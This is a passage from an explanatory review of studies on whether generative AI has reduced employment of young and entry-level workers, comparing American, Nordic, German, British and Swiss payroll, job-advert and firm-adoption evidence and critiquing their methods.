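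A general slowdown in hiring could also look like an effect of AI on young workers. A firm that normally replaces 40% of its junior staff and 10% of its senior staff each year would lose 10% of its juniors but only 2.5% of its seniors if it cut all hiring by a quarter and departures didn't change. Meng and Chen found that hiring rates in exposed industries, compared with other industries, had held up at least as well for young workers as for older ones. This fits a general slowdown, although a fall in the number of young workers also raises their hiring rate by shrinking its denominator. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap also appears among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations depend about equally on new hires.

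### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published a much larger estimate, that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

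The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the shortfall of 1.5 million is measured against the earlier trend. White-collar employment was about 31.9 million, 4.5% below the roughly 33.4 million it would have reached on that trend. Spread over the seven years since 2019, the gap is roughly 0.65 percentage points of growth a year. If growth would have slowed by that much anyway, no jobs are missing. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes of the slowdown.

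Their figures on job adverts relate more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the broader economy had hardly changed.

### What exposure cannot show

All these studies rank occupations or industries by exposure, and none has data on which employers use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't add this information to the ADP data because ADP removes the firms' identities. A law firm that has replaced its trainees with AI gets the same exposure score as one that bans chatbots. If the second firm also stopped hiring trainees, that would suggest a cause other than AI, or perhaps that it was losing clients to the first, but researchers can't make that comparison with these data.

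The ADP study's closest measure of AI adoption is how much each state's residents use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and it fell least where use was lightest. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but a technology slump could also produce it. States with many software companies would suffer most from a slump, and their residents probably use Claude more.

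## Does the same pattern appear in Swedish, Finnish and other European records?

Sweden and Finland keep monthly payroll records of nearly all employees, so researchers there can check whether the fall in young people's employment is limited to ADP's customers. The results so far are mixed. In Sweden, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by about 5.5% relative to other jobs at the same employers by early 2025, but a very similar comparison in Finland showed no fall. A weakness in the Swedish occupation codes could also account for a good part of the fall measured there.

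### Comparing jobs at the same employer

Both studies adapt the within-firm regression that Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran on the ADP records. Researchers take one age group and count how many people of that age each employer has in each exposure group in each month. The Swedish version then fits

ln(n(f,q,t) + 1) = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + δ(t) × High(q) + ε(f,q,t)

where n(f,q,t) is the number of young workers at employer f in exposure group q in month t. High(q) is 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations and 0 for the rest. The term α(f,q) captures the employer's usual number of young workers in that group. The term β(f,t) absorbs anything that hits the whole employer in that month, such as a lost contract or a general hiring freeze. That leaves δ(t), which measures how much more or less the most exposed jobs changed than the employer's other jobs, and ε(f,q,t), which is noise. The added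 1 is there because zero has no logarithm, and many employers have no young workers in a given group.

Suppose an insurer has 40 young workers in exposed jobs and 20 in other jobs. Two years later it has 34 and 18. Leaving out the added 1, its contribution to δ is

ln(34/40) − ln(18/20) = −0.1625 + 0.1054 = −0.057

or −5.7 log points. Had the exposed jobs fallen to 36 instead, both groups would have shrunk by 10% and the estimate would be zero, even though the insurer would have six fewer young workers. The regression also learns nothing from a translation agency where every job is highly exposed, because there is no other group to compare.

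### Swedish job adverts and interest rates

Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, first looked at 4.6 million adverts on the Swedish public employment service's job site. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out in November. The fall in adverts should have started in April if higher interest rates caused it, and after November if AI did.

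Job adverts for the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 12.7 log points relative to other adverts after the first interest rate rise. They fell by another 6.2 log points after ChatGPT's release, but this second fall is not statistically significant. Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the general decline in adverts is due more to interest rates than to AI.

Seven months is a short window, though, and the central bank kept raising rates until September 2023, so the effects of higher interest rates and chatbots overlap. The result also depends on how exposure to AI is measured. The main estimates use DAIOE, an index that matches AI's results on benchmark tests to what each occupation involves. With the score of Eloundou and colleagues, the fall is only 2.2 log points after the rate rise but a statistically significant 9.6 after ChatGPT, which points to AI. None of these effects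 remains significant once each occupation is allowed its own trend, so the adverts don't clearly show whether interest rates or AI caused the fall.

### What Swedish payrolls show

To measure employment, Lodefalk and colleagues used the monthly declarations that every Swedish employer sends to the tax agency, from January 2019 to June 2025. They linked these to registers of workers' age, sex and occupation.

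| Age | Most exposed jobs relative to other jobs at the same employer, first half of 2025 (log points) | What the trend before 2022 would have added by then (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −5.5 | +0.4 |
| 26–30 | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| 31–34 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| 35–40 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| 41–49 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| 50 and over | +1.3 | +1.9 |

The fall came late. For the youngest group, the estimates stayed near zero throughout 2023, dropped to −2.9 in the first half of 2024 and reached −5.5 a year later. The average fall over the whole period since ChatGPT's release is only 1.0%.

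If the design works, exposed and other jobs at the same employer should have moved together before 2022. Formal tests reject this for all six age groups. Lodefalk and colleagues reply that with 12 to 30 million observations per group, a test will detect even trivial gaps, and that the early gaps never exceeded 1.6 log points. They add that the trend among the young was slightly upward, so it can't explain a fall. They also tested a false treatment date of July 2022 and found no sustained fall until 2024.

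Those answers are fair for the young, but not for the 1.3% rise among the over-50s, because the earlier trend alone would have produced a rise of 1.9%. The paper advises caution about that gain, and AI may have had no effect on it.

The 5.5% is also hard to translate into jobs. In the youngest group, 70% of the combinations of employer, exposure group and month have no workers, and the average is 1.8. With numbers this small, the added 1 matters a lot. An employer that goes from one young worker to none has lost all of them, but the formula gives ln(1) − ln(2), a fall of 50%. The regression also gives a café with two young workers as much weight as a bank with two hundred. Lodefalk and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis with a Poisson regression, which handles zeros directly and which the American and Finnish studies used.

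### Occupation codes that stop in 2023

A more serious problem is that the payroll data run to June 2025 but the occupation register ends in 2023. From January 2024, the study uses each worker's occupation from 2023, or from an earlier year if that is missing, and leaves out anyone with no occupation code. The share of workers without a code rose from about 10% in 2023 to 15% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

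An employer might have eight programmers aged 22 to 25. Each year two of them turn 26 and two new graduates replace them. In the 2024 records, the new graduates appear under the job they had in 2023, perhaps shop work, or don't appear at all. The employer now seems to have six young programmers, and possibly two young shop assistants, although its hiring hasn't changed.

This would produce a fall that starts in early 2024, grows over time, and is largest at the ages when people move from student jobs to graduate ones. In Sweden those ages run well past 25, since the median graduate is 27 or 28. The estimates in the table closely match this pattern. Lodefalk and colleagues date the fall to the same months but link it to the spread of AI tools in firms.

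The paper argues that people with missing occupation codes would mostly have held less exposed jobs, because only 13% of young people who first appeared in the records in 2023 were in the most exposed quarter of occupations, compared with 28% of the whole workforce. That argument covers newcomers who have no code, but not graduates who carry an old one. The paper claims that old codes would make the gap between young and old workers look smaller, but in the programmer example they make it larger. It also says that its core results are strongest in 2023, when the codes are most complete, but its own half-year estimates for 2023 are close to zero.

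The distortion appears large in the raw counts. By early 2025, recorded employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 44% since October 2022, compared with 11% in other occupations. A real fall of that size in little over two years would be extraordinary, and the paper acknowledges that missing codes explain part of it. To estimate how much, researchers could treat the 2020 register as the last one and check whether young people's jobs in exposed occupations then appear to disappear in 2021 and 2022.

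In a ProMarket article, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report that the adjustment came almost entirely from fewer hires, with a change in separations only about a quarter as large. Missing or outdated occupation codes would produce the same pattern. A graduate who joins a bank as an analyst counts as a hire into an exposed job only if the register has recorded the new job.

### Young women

In the Swedish data, the average fall since ChatGPT's release was 1.6% for women aged 22 to 25 and 0.7% for men of the same age. Part of the difference comes from the jobs they do. Payroll administrators, for example, are among the most exposed workers in Sweden, and 82% of them are women. When Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted the young women's occupations to match the men's, the women's fall shrank to 1.3%, which removes about a third of the gap. (The ProMarket article gives two-fifths.) The same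 adjustment eliminated the 0.9% fall among women aged 41 to 49.

The rest of the gap could mean that young women do worse than young men in the same occupation. But young men's employment in less exposed jobs was also shrinking, which makes the fall in their exposed jobs look small by comparison. Lodefalk and colleagues therefore seem right to trust the explanation based on occupations more than the remainder.

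### Finland

*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeats the main ADP analyses with Finland's Incomes Register, the tax authority's national pay database. The data cover about 1.29 million private-sector employees a month and run to September 2025.

In simple headcounts across five exposure groups, employment of 26–30-year-olds declined slightly after 2022, by about as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment rose and fell with the seasons, again without a lasting gap between the groups. Ranking occupations by how much people use Claude for their tasks didn't change the results, nor did separating automating from augmenting use, a distinction that mattered a lot in the ADP data. In the within-employer regression, young people's employment grew, if anything, slightly faster in the more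 exposed groups.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen present these estimates as graphs and don't state how large a fall they can rule out, so their title is somewhat too strong. They also contrast Finland with a fall of 15 to 16 log points in an earlier version of the ADP study. The ADP estimate for the most exposed fifth has since shrunk to about 5 log points, so the two countries are now closer by that measure, though the simple headcounts still differ.

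### Why might Sweden and Finland differ?

The two studies share a basic design but differ in many details.

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Private and public | Private only |
| Smallest employers in the regression | Five workers | Ten workers in each age group every month |
| Main exposure score | DAIOE | Eloundou and colleagues |
| Comparison | Most exposed quarter with the rest | Each higher group with the least exposed |
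| Regression | Logarithm of workers plus one | Poisson |
| Last month of data | June 2025 | September 2025 |

The exposure score probably doesn't explain the difference between the Swedish and Finnish results. It changed the results for Swedish job adverts, but Lodefalk and colleagues report in ProMarket that the fall in employment barely changed when they used Finland's score and reweighted their sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations.

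Firm size doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The Finnish rule removes most small employers from the regression, which would therefore miss a fall that happened only at those firms. But the simple headcounts don't apply the rule, and they show no gap. Kauhanen and Rouvinen also took the rule from the ADP study, which found a gap despite using it.

Public employers are harder to rule out as a reason the two studies differ. If Swedish municipalities and agencies cut junior office posts, the cuts would appear in the Swedish study but not in the Finnish one. Reweighting by industry partly corrects for this, but a Swedish estimate for private employers alone would be a better test.

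Finns start their careers late. Only about 20% of those who begin a bachelor's degree do so straight after school, compared with more than 90% in the United States, so a Finnish 23-year-old may still be a student with a part-time job. This might explain why Finland differs from the United States at ages 22 to 25, but not why it differs from Sweden, where people also graduate late, or why Finns aged 26 to 30 show no gap.

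The share of employed Finns who had recently used generative AI at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. So use was fairly low when the Swedish decline began, but the Finnish data run well into 2025 and still show no gap. Swedish firms may have adopted AI faster, as Lodefalk and colleagues suggest, but neither study's data show which employers used it.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen's preferred explanation is job protection, which is weakest in the United States and close to the rich-country average in Finland. They think Finnish firms may respond to AI with hiring freezes, natural turnover and retraining instead of dismissals. But a hiring freeze would still reduce the number of young workers, and they found no such reduction in exposed jobs. Sweden also protects its workers, with a last-in-first-out rule for redundancies. Denmark has weak protection by comparison, and researchers there also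 found no job losses that they could trace to employers' use of chatbots.

The remaining possible explanation is that the Swedish occupation codes are outdated. The Finnish register has its own occupation codes, and if employers keep them up to date, Finnish graduates are counted under their new jobs from the start. Using Finland's exposure score on Swedish workers wouldn't fix the problem, because they would still get the score for the wrong job. Until someone repeats the Swedish analysis with newer codes, outdated codes seem at least as likely to explain the disagreement as any real difference between the two countries.

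### Germany, Britain and Switzerland

German researchers have linked records too, and their results are closer to Finland's. heise online's *Federal Government* reports that the labour ministry, answering a question from the Greens in parliament, cited studies by the Institute for Employment Research (IAB). According to the ministry, the studies found no significant decline among young employees attributable to language models. Unemployment among under-30s in computing and engineering has risen slightly more than elsewhere, which the ministry blames on the weak economy. Germany's apprenticeships may also protect young workers, because trainees are already on the payroll when they qualify. In 2024, employers retained a record 79% of newly qualified trainees.

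Storm and colleagues used the IAB's records and job adverts. Kauhanen and Rouvinen summarise the study as finding no meaningful displacement on average. Workers with deep expertise gained, while non-experts, often including juniors, faced a higher risk of displacement. The study measures AI by the demand for AI skills in local job adverts, so its results aren't directly comparable with the Nordic ones.

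Slow adoption could partly explain the calm. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), the research institute IWH cites a survey in which 24% of German firms used generative AI in 2025 and 67% had no plans to. IAB (2026) treats such answers as a lower limit, because staff can use AI without their employer's knowledge, and cites an estimate that 31% of German employees used it at work that year. Vacancies fell more in technical, knowledge-based and creative occupations than in others, but IWH says its data can't separate the effect of AI from that of the weak economy.

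The main evidence for Britain comes from LinkedIn profiles and job adverts, which are less complete than payroll records. Klein Teeselink found that junior positions fell at firms with more exposed staff, while senior ones hardly changed. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe the effect as a 0.4% reduction for each standard deviation of exposure. Lodefalk and colleagues quote a fall of 5.8% from the same study, presumably from a different comparison. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) now offers a better British exposure score, built from the tasks that British workers say they do. Researchers therefore no longer have to assume that British jobs involve the same work as American jobs with the same title.

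In Switzerland, Goller and colleagues found that young people searched much less for apprenticeships after ChatGPT's release, especially in occupations that need strong language and reasoning skills. The number of signed contracts didn't fall at first, but the quality of applicants for exposed office jobs did. If enough young people avoid exposed occupations, a within-employer comparison will eventually show a fall in their employment that looks just like a cut in hiring.

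## Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer people?

The payroll records from Sweden, Finland and ADP don't show whether an employer uses AI. Two American studies add this information from commercial data. Both measure employment with data from Revelio Labs, a company that builds work histories from LinkedIn and similar career profiles. In one study, junior employment fell by about 9% at firms that adopted generative AI, while in the other, entry-level employment rose by 12% at the firms that spent most on AI. Much of this apparent contradiction seems to come from which firms each study counts as adopters.

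### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used job adverts to identify adopters. In the May 2026 revision, they searched nearly 200 million American adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out those for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a firm's own work. They count a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert by March 2025. Only 10,433 of the 281,111 firms meet this definition, but they hold 16% of the jobs because they average 546 staff, compared with 108 at other firms.

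The profiles cover 65 million workers, and Revelio assigns each job a seniority level. Junior employment at adopters and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. Within the next six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm also gives a fall of about 9%.

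The fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring. Relative to other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter after 2022, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. The drop in hiring is probably closer to 25% than to the roughly 80% that Hosseini and Lichtinger report. They compare it with an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter, which appears to cover all firms. Adopters are much larger and hire about 15 juniors a quarter, judging from the study's descriptive statistics. The smaller estimate also fits the employment result better, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 after six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

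Adopters also seem to have changed what juniors do. In a sample of 1,000 firms, the tasks most exposed to AI became rarer in adopters' junior adverts but not in their senior ones, although the result for juniors is only marginally significant. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* finds a similar shift in American adverts in general. It attributes 52% of the fall in their AI exposure from late 2023 onward to firms advertising different kinds of jobs and 39% to firms rewriting the tasks within jobs.

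The timing is harder to explain. Junior employment at adopters started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when only about 500 of the 10,433 firms had advertised for an integrator. The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2025. Most of the early fall must therefore have happened at firms that hadn't yet adopted AI by the study's measure. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that these firms expected AI to take over junior work and stopped hiring in advance, which is cheaper than dismissing people later.

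When firms are lined up by the date of their first integrator advert, junior employment stayed flat until the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. If firms had been cutting back in anticipation, some of the fall would probably have come before the advert. This comparison looks more like an effect of AI than the one by calendar date, which may include something else that hit this kind of firm in early 2023.

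The technology slump is the obvious alternative explanation for the fall, since 24% of adopters are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms. But Hosseini and Lichtinger find that the fall remains when they compare firms within the same sector, and that adopters were not unusually sensitive to interest rates before 2022.

One of their own results is more consistent with a hiring boom and bust. Between 2018 and 2022, exposed junior jobs grew relative to less exposed ones by about 14 log points more at adopters than at other firms. By early 2025, half of that relative gain had disappeared. This could be a correction after over-hiring, but only if the correction spared senior staff in exposed occupations, whose numbers kept growing.

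### Businesses that pay for AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, joined the payment records of 21,559 American customers of Ramp, a payment-card company, to Revelio's profiles up to February 2026. A business becomes an adopter in the first of three consecutive months in which it pays AI vendors at least $100. The researchers then ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. I call roughly the top third heavy spenders and the rest light spenders.

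| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median staff growth in the year before adoption (for firms that never adopted, the year to December 2024) | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Effect on total staff | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
| Effect on entry-level staff | – | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

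The effects are averages over the first two years. At heavy spenders, the estimated gain in total staff is 2% after three months, 21% after a year and 32% after eighteen months, but few firms have reached the later months, so the later estimates have little weight in the average. Staff numbers grew in most kinds of work, including customer service and engineering. The gain is statistically significant in only one sector, information, which includes software and internet firms.

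Heavy spenders are small firms that together employ only about 5% of the people who work at adopters in the sample. A 10.2% gain in their employment comes to roughly 4,500 jobs. A 0.6% fall in employment at the light spenders would cancel that gain, and the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish such a fall from no change. The study therefore provides little evidence that adopters as a whole added jobs.

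Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp and Simon works for Revelio, so all three are studying their employers' data. That doesn't make their estimates wrong, and they acknowledge how unusual the adopters are. But they end the paper by advising young people to choose employers that use AI, which goes well beyond the evidence, since most of the adopters showed no gain in entry-level jobs.

### Firms that were already growing

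Growing firms are more likely to buy AI, which strongly affects any comparison of hiring between firms that adopt it and firms that don't. Suppose there are three firms, and one adopts AI at the start of 2025.

| Invented firms | Staff growth in 2024 | Staff growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts at the start of 2025 | 6% | 10% |
| Adopts a year later | 6% | 6% |
| Never adopts | 2% | 2% |

In 2025, the adopter grows 8 percentage points faster than the firm that never adopts, but it was already growing 4 points faster the year before. Comparing it with the later adopter removes that earlier difference and leaves a gap of 4 points.

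The same arithmetic applies to the real firms. If heavy spenders and firms that never adopted had kept growing at their earlier median rates, the gap between them would have averaged about 7 log points over the next two years. Kharazian and colleagues measured a gap of 11.8, so more than half of it could be a continuation of earlier growth. They therefore prefer to compare adopters with firms in the same spending group that adopted later, and this comparison gives the 10.2%.

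Later adopters are a better comparison, but a firm may still adopt AI just as something else leads it to hire. Suppose the first invented firm raised money from investors in late 2024 and spent it on both software and staff, while the later adopter raised its money a year later. The remaining 4 points would then be an effect of the investment, which also paid for the AI. This is a realistic worry, since venture capital backs 34% of the adopters in the Ramp data and under 10% of the other firms. Heavy spenders' headcount also differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, and chance alone would usually produce at most one such month.

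The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The average heavy spender has 27 staff and initially pays about $900 a month for AI. It seems unlikely that this spending alone would lead it to hire eight or nine more people within eighteen months, although the spending may well rise after the first few months.

In *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (Herrera 2026), Brynjolfsson raises another objection to the Ramp study, that adopters may be growing by taking market share from other firms. Kharazian told Herrera that many of the firms were already growing fast but grew even faster after adopting AI. This answers the objection about earlier growth but doesn't show whether adopters took market share from rivals.

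Earlier growth is less of a problem for Hosseini and Lichtinger's result. The adopting firms in their study were also growing, at least in senior jobs, but general growth would tend to hide a fall in junior employment rather than cause one.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Looking for firms that advertise for AI integrators identifies different adopters than looking for firms with a $100 monthly AI bill. A company that hires someone to build AI into its procedures probably intends to change how it works. One that buys a few chatbot subscriptions may not, and Hosseini and Lichtinger, who call this "silent" adoption, would count it as a non-adopter. Their comparison group therefore includes some AI users, which probably makes the measured fall too small. Their adopters also include some consultancies that integrate AI for clients.

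The firms in the job-advert study are much closer in size to Ramp's light spenders than to its heavy ones, and the two sets of results for these larger firms are compatible. In the job-advert study, junior employment starts to fall two quarters after adoption and is down 8% after two years, an average fall of perhaps 3% or 4% over the whole period. That average is within the margin of error of Ramp's estimate for entry-level staff at light spenders, which is −1.7%, with a range from about −5% to +2%. Entry-level workers' share of staff also fell by half a percentage point at light spenders, while it rose by 1.1 points at heavy spenders.

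Other evidence suggests that small firms respond differently from established ones. Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) describes a study by the payroll company Gusto of 2,262 of its customers. Adopters with fewer than ten employees grew by 10% more in a year than similar non-adopters, while those with ten or more showed no change. The small firms mostly hired hands-on workers, such as cooks and therapists. Gusto warns that early adopters may differ in ways it can't observe.

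Rice and Guerrini found slower employment growth at listed companies after they adopted AI. The slowdown was clearest at companies with mid-sized assets, where it was 1.9 percentage points a year, and it remained when American technology firms were excluded. Executives' expectations also differed by company size in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, with larger companies more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs and smaller ones more likely to expect an increase in technical jobs.

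A growing firm can still hire fewer beginners. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studies firms that adopted an AI coding assistant. These firms were already growing faster than others before the tool was launched. After adopting it, they hired fewer early-career workers from outside and shifted towards experienced staff with advanced degrees, but no more people left than before. This matches the job-advert study, and here the researchers know which AI tool the firms used.

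Career profiles cover managers and professionals better than other workers, and people update them late. If someone starts a job in January but doesn't add it to LinkedIn until June, the hire is missing from data that researchers download in April. People who lose a job may also leave it on their profile for months, so the finding that junior departures didn't rise is less certain than it would be with payroll data.

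Late updates bias the comparison only if they are more or less common at adopters than at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger reduced the problem by downloading the profiles again in April 2026, more than a year after their study period ended. They also found that the differences between LinkedIn and official statistics in the mix of industries and occupations hardly changed between 2021 and 2025. Both studies use Revelio's data, so faults in the profiles are unlikely to be the main reason their results differ. Danish researchers avoid these faults by linking surveys of AI use to official records.

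### Winners and losers of an AI grant

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (Hellsten, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that all wanted to adopt AI. In 2019 and 2020, Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency, awarded grants of up to 500,000 kronor (about $50,000) to help small and medium-sized firms start their first AI project. The study follows 53 applicants that won a grant and 137 that didn't.

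Experts chose the most promising projects and the most capable teams, so the winners weren't a random group. To make the groups more alike, the researchers gave more weight to rejected firms whose outcomes before the grants had followed a similar path to the winners'. This method is called synthetic difference-in-differences.

Five years after the grant, winners were 24 percentage points more likely than the comparison firms to advertise a job in a given year. Only firms from the 2019 round had reached that point. The average effect over all years was 8 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The extra adverts were for white-collar jobs. Hellsten and colleagues think firms wanted to expand but couldn't find people with the right skills.

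The study found no detectable change in employment, but it could have missed a large one. After five years, firms with an average of 34 employees had an estimated one extra employee, with a margin of error from about 11 fewer to 13 more. The study could not have distinguished a 9% fall or a 10% rise from no change.

The programme also provides only a little evidence on generative AI. It focused on machine learning, in which software learns from data to make predictions. One winner used it to forecast production delays, and another to schedule buses to save fuel. ChatGPT was released two or three years after the grants, and the later results cover its first two years, but rejected applicants could buy it as easily as winners could. The comparison therefore measures the value of an early start with machine learning, not the effect of having generative AI.

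### Freelancers who never appear on a payroll

A firm can also use AI to replace people it doesn't employ, such as freelancers. Payment records can show what the same firm spends on freelancers and on AI, whereas Upwork's data on job postings couldn't show whether clients who stopped hiring freelance writers had turned to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's records to follow firms that were paying for freelancers through Upwork, Fiverr and five similar websites in early 2022. More than half of the firms that used these websites in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Over roughly the same period, payments to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85% of total spending.

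Stevens estimated how much AI replaced freelance work by comparing firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had hardly used them. By late 2025, freelancers' share of spending had fallen 15 percentage points more at the most reliant firms, and AI's share had risen 0.8 points more. Dividing the rise by the fall gives about 5 cents of extra AI spending for each dollar less spent on freelancers. Stevens estimates 3 cents for these firms and 30 cents for the next most reliant group.

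These ratios may understate what it costs to replace a freelancer with AI. Stevens grouped firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter, so the top group includes some that were in the middle of an unusually big project. Their spending would have dropped once the project ended, with or without AI, which makes AI look like a cheaper substitute than it is. The most reliant firms' freelance spending had been significantly higher in late 2021, so it may already have been falling before ChatGPT. The figures also leave out AI from Google and Microsoft, and any staff time spent getting the tools to work.

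Payroll records would miss this kind of displacement because firms pay freelancers as suppliers. For example, a company with five employees might stop paying a freelance copywriter $2,000 a month through Upwork and spend an extra $60 a month on AI, which matches Stevens's 3 cents per dollar. Its payroll still shows five people, and if the copywriter was self-employed, no separation appears in any payroll record. If the company later hires a marketing manager who writes the copy with AI, linked records will show an adopter that increased its staff by 20%, although the same number of people work for it as when it used the freelancer.

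## Why do two Danish studies of linked records reach different results?

Two teams have linked Danish surveys of AI use to payroll records, with different results. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers who encouraged their staff to use chatbots had neither gained nor lost jobs relative to other employers by the end of 2024. The Danish central bank's working paper *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen about 11% behind in employment by late 2025.

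Both teams took their employment data from the same monthly register, so the disagreement must come from how they identified adopters, which employers they compared, or what they assumed would have happened without AI.

### Workplaces that encourage chatbots

The first version of the first study was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The March 2026 revision relies mainly on the late-2024 round of the survey, which covered about 7,000 workplaces in the 11 exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard count a workplace as an adopter if a worker there says the employer encourages chatbot use. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged it, another 21% said their employer allowed it, and 6% said their employer banned it.

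Workers whose employers encourage chatbots use them much more. Where the employer did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one every day. Where the employer encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one for work and 28% used one every day. The employers who encouraged chatbots looked much like those who didn't. A firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, so existing differences between employers that adopt chatbots and those that don't are less of a worry than in most studies.

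Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT came out. The gap has hardly changed since, and the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Chatbots also had no clear effect on the earnings of people who used them every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Total employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't change either, to within about 2%.

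Young people did lose ground in Denmark. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the share of jobs in the 11 occupations held by 22–25-year-olds fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. But the fall was not concentrated at adopters. Relative to other workplaces, the young share at encouraging workplaces fell by at most a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, even that largest possible fall would contribute only

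0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

or about a quarter of the decline. This calculation assumes that AI had no effect at the other workplaces. If employers of both kinds stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, comparing the two groups would show nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline, along with the state of the economy.

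### Saved time, new tasks and new occupations

Chatbot users said the tools saved them about 3% of their working hours on average, from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. Of those who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, about 30% did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

These figures make the lack of job losses less surprising. About 60% of the workers surveyed had used a chatbot for work, so the time saved comes to about 1.8% of the hours of all workers surveyed. If every employer had cut jobs to match the time saved, headcount would have fallen by less than 2%, a drop the study could easily have missed.

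Some of the time went into new work that chatbots had created, and such work doesn't always make anyone more productive. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content or ideas, 35% involved checking the output or enforcing rules, and 26% involved fitting the tools into existing procedures. For example, lawyers wrote policies on AI use, and software developers tuned their coding assistants. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils' use of it.

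Occupation was the only outcome in the official records associated with chatbot use. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had recently moved into it. The association was strongest among IT support staff and also appeared among office clerks, but not among teachers or accountants, who need years of training.

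Chatbots may have helped people move into these jobs by giving them knowledge they lacked, or newcomers may have had more use for a chatbot. The link between chatbot use and moving into these jobs was no stronger where the employer encouraged chatbots, so it seems to depend on the worker. The movers' earnings grew quickly, but they were too few to raise average earnings.

### Firms that fell below their own path

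The Nationalbank team identified adopters from Statistics Denmark's official survey of firms' IT use. Eurostat dropped the AI questions from the survey's European version in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them. Bonin and colleagues could therefore tell which firms used AI for the first time in 2023. Use among surveyed firms rose from 15% that year to 43% in 2025, almost entirely because of tools that generate text and code. Use had reached 59% by September 2026, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026).

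The adopters were larger than other firms and had more educated staff, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. Bonin and colleagues instead fitted a line to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022, extended it, and measured how far the firm ended up from it. In simplified form, the distance is

d(f,t) = ln n(f,t) − [a(f) + b(f) × t]

where n(f,t) is firm f's employment in month t, in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). The terms a(f) and b(f) are the starting level and growth rate from 2021–2022. The result is the average distance among adopters minus the average among firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

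A "fall" in this study can mean slower growth. Suppose a firm had 40 workers at the end of 2022 and had been growing by 5% a year. On that path, it would have 44.1 workers two years later. If it has 42, it is 4.9 log points below the path, even though it has added two workers.

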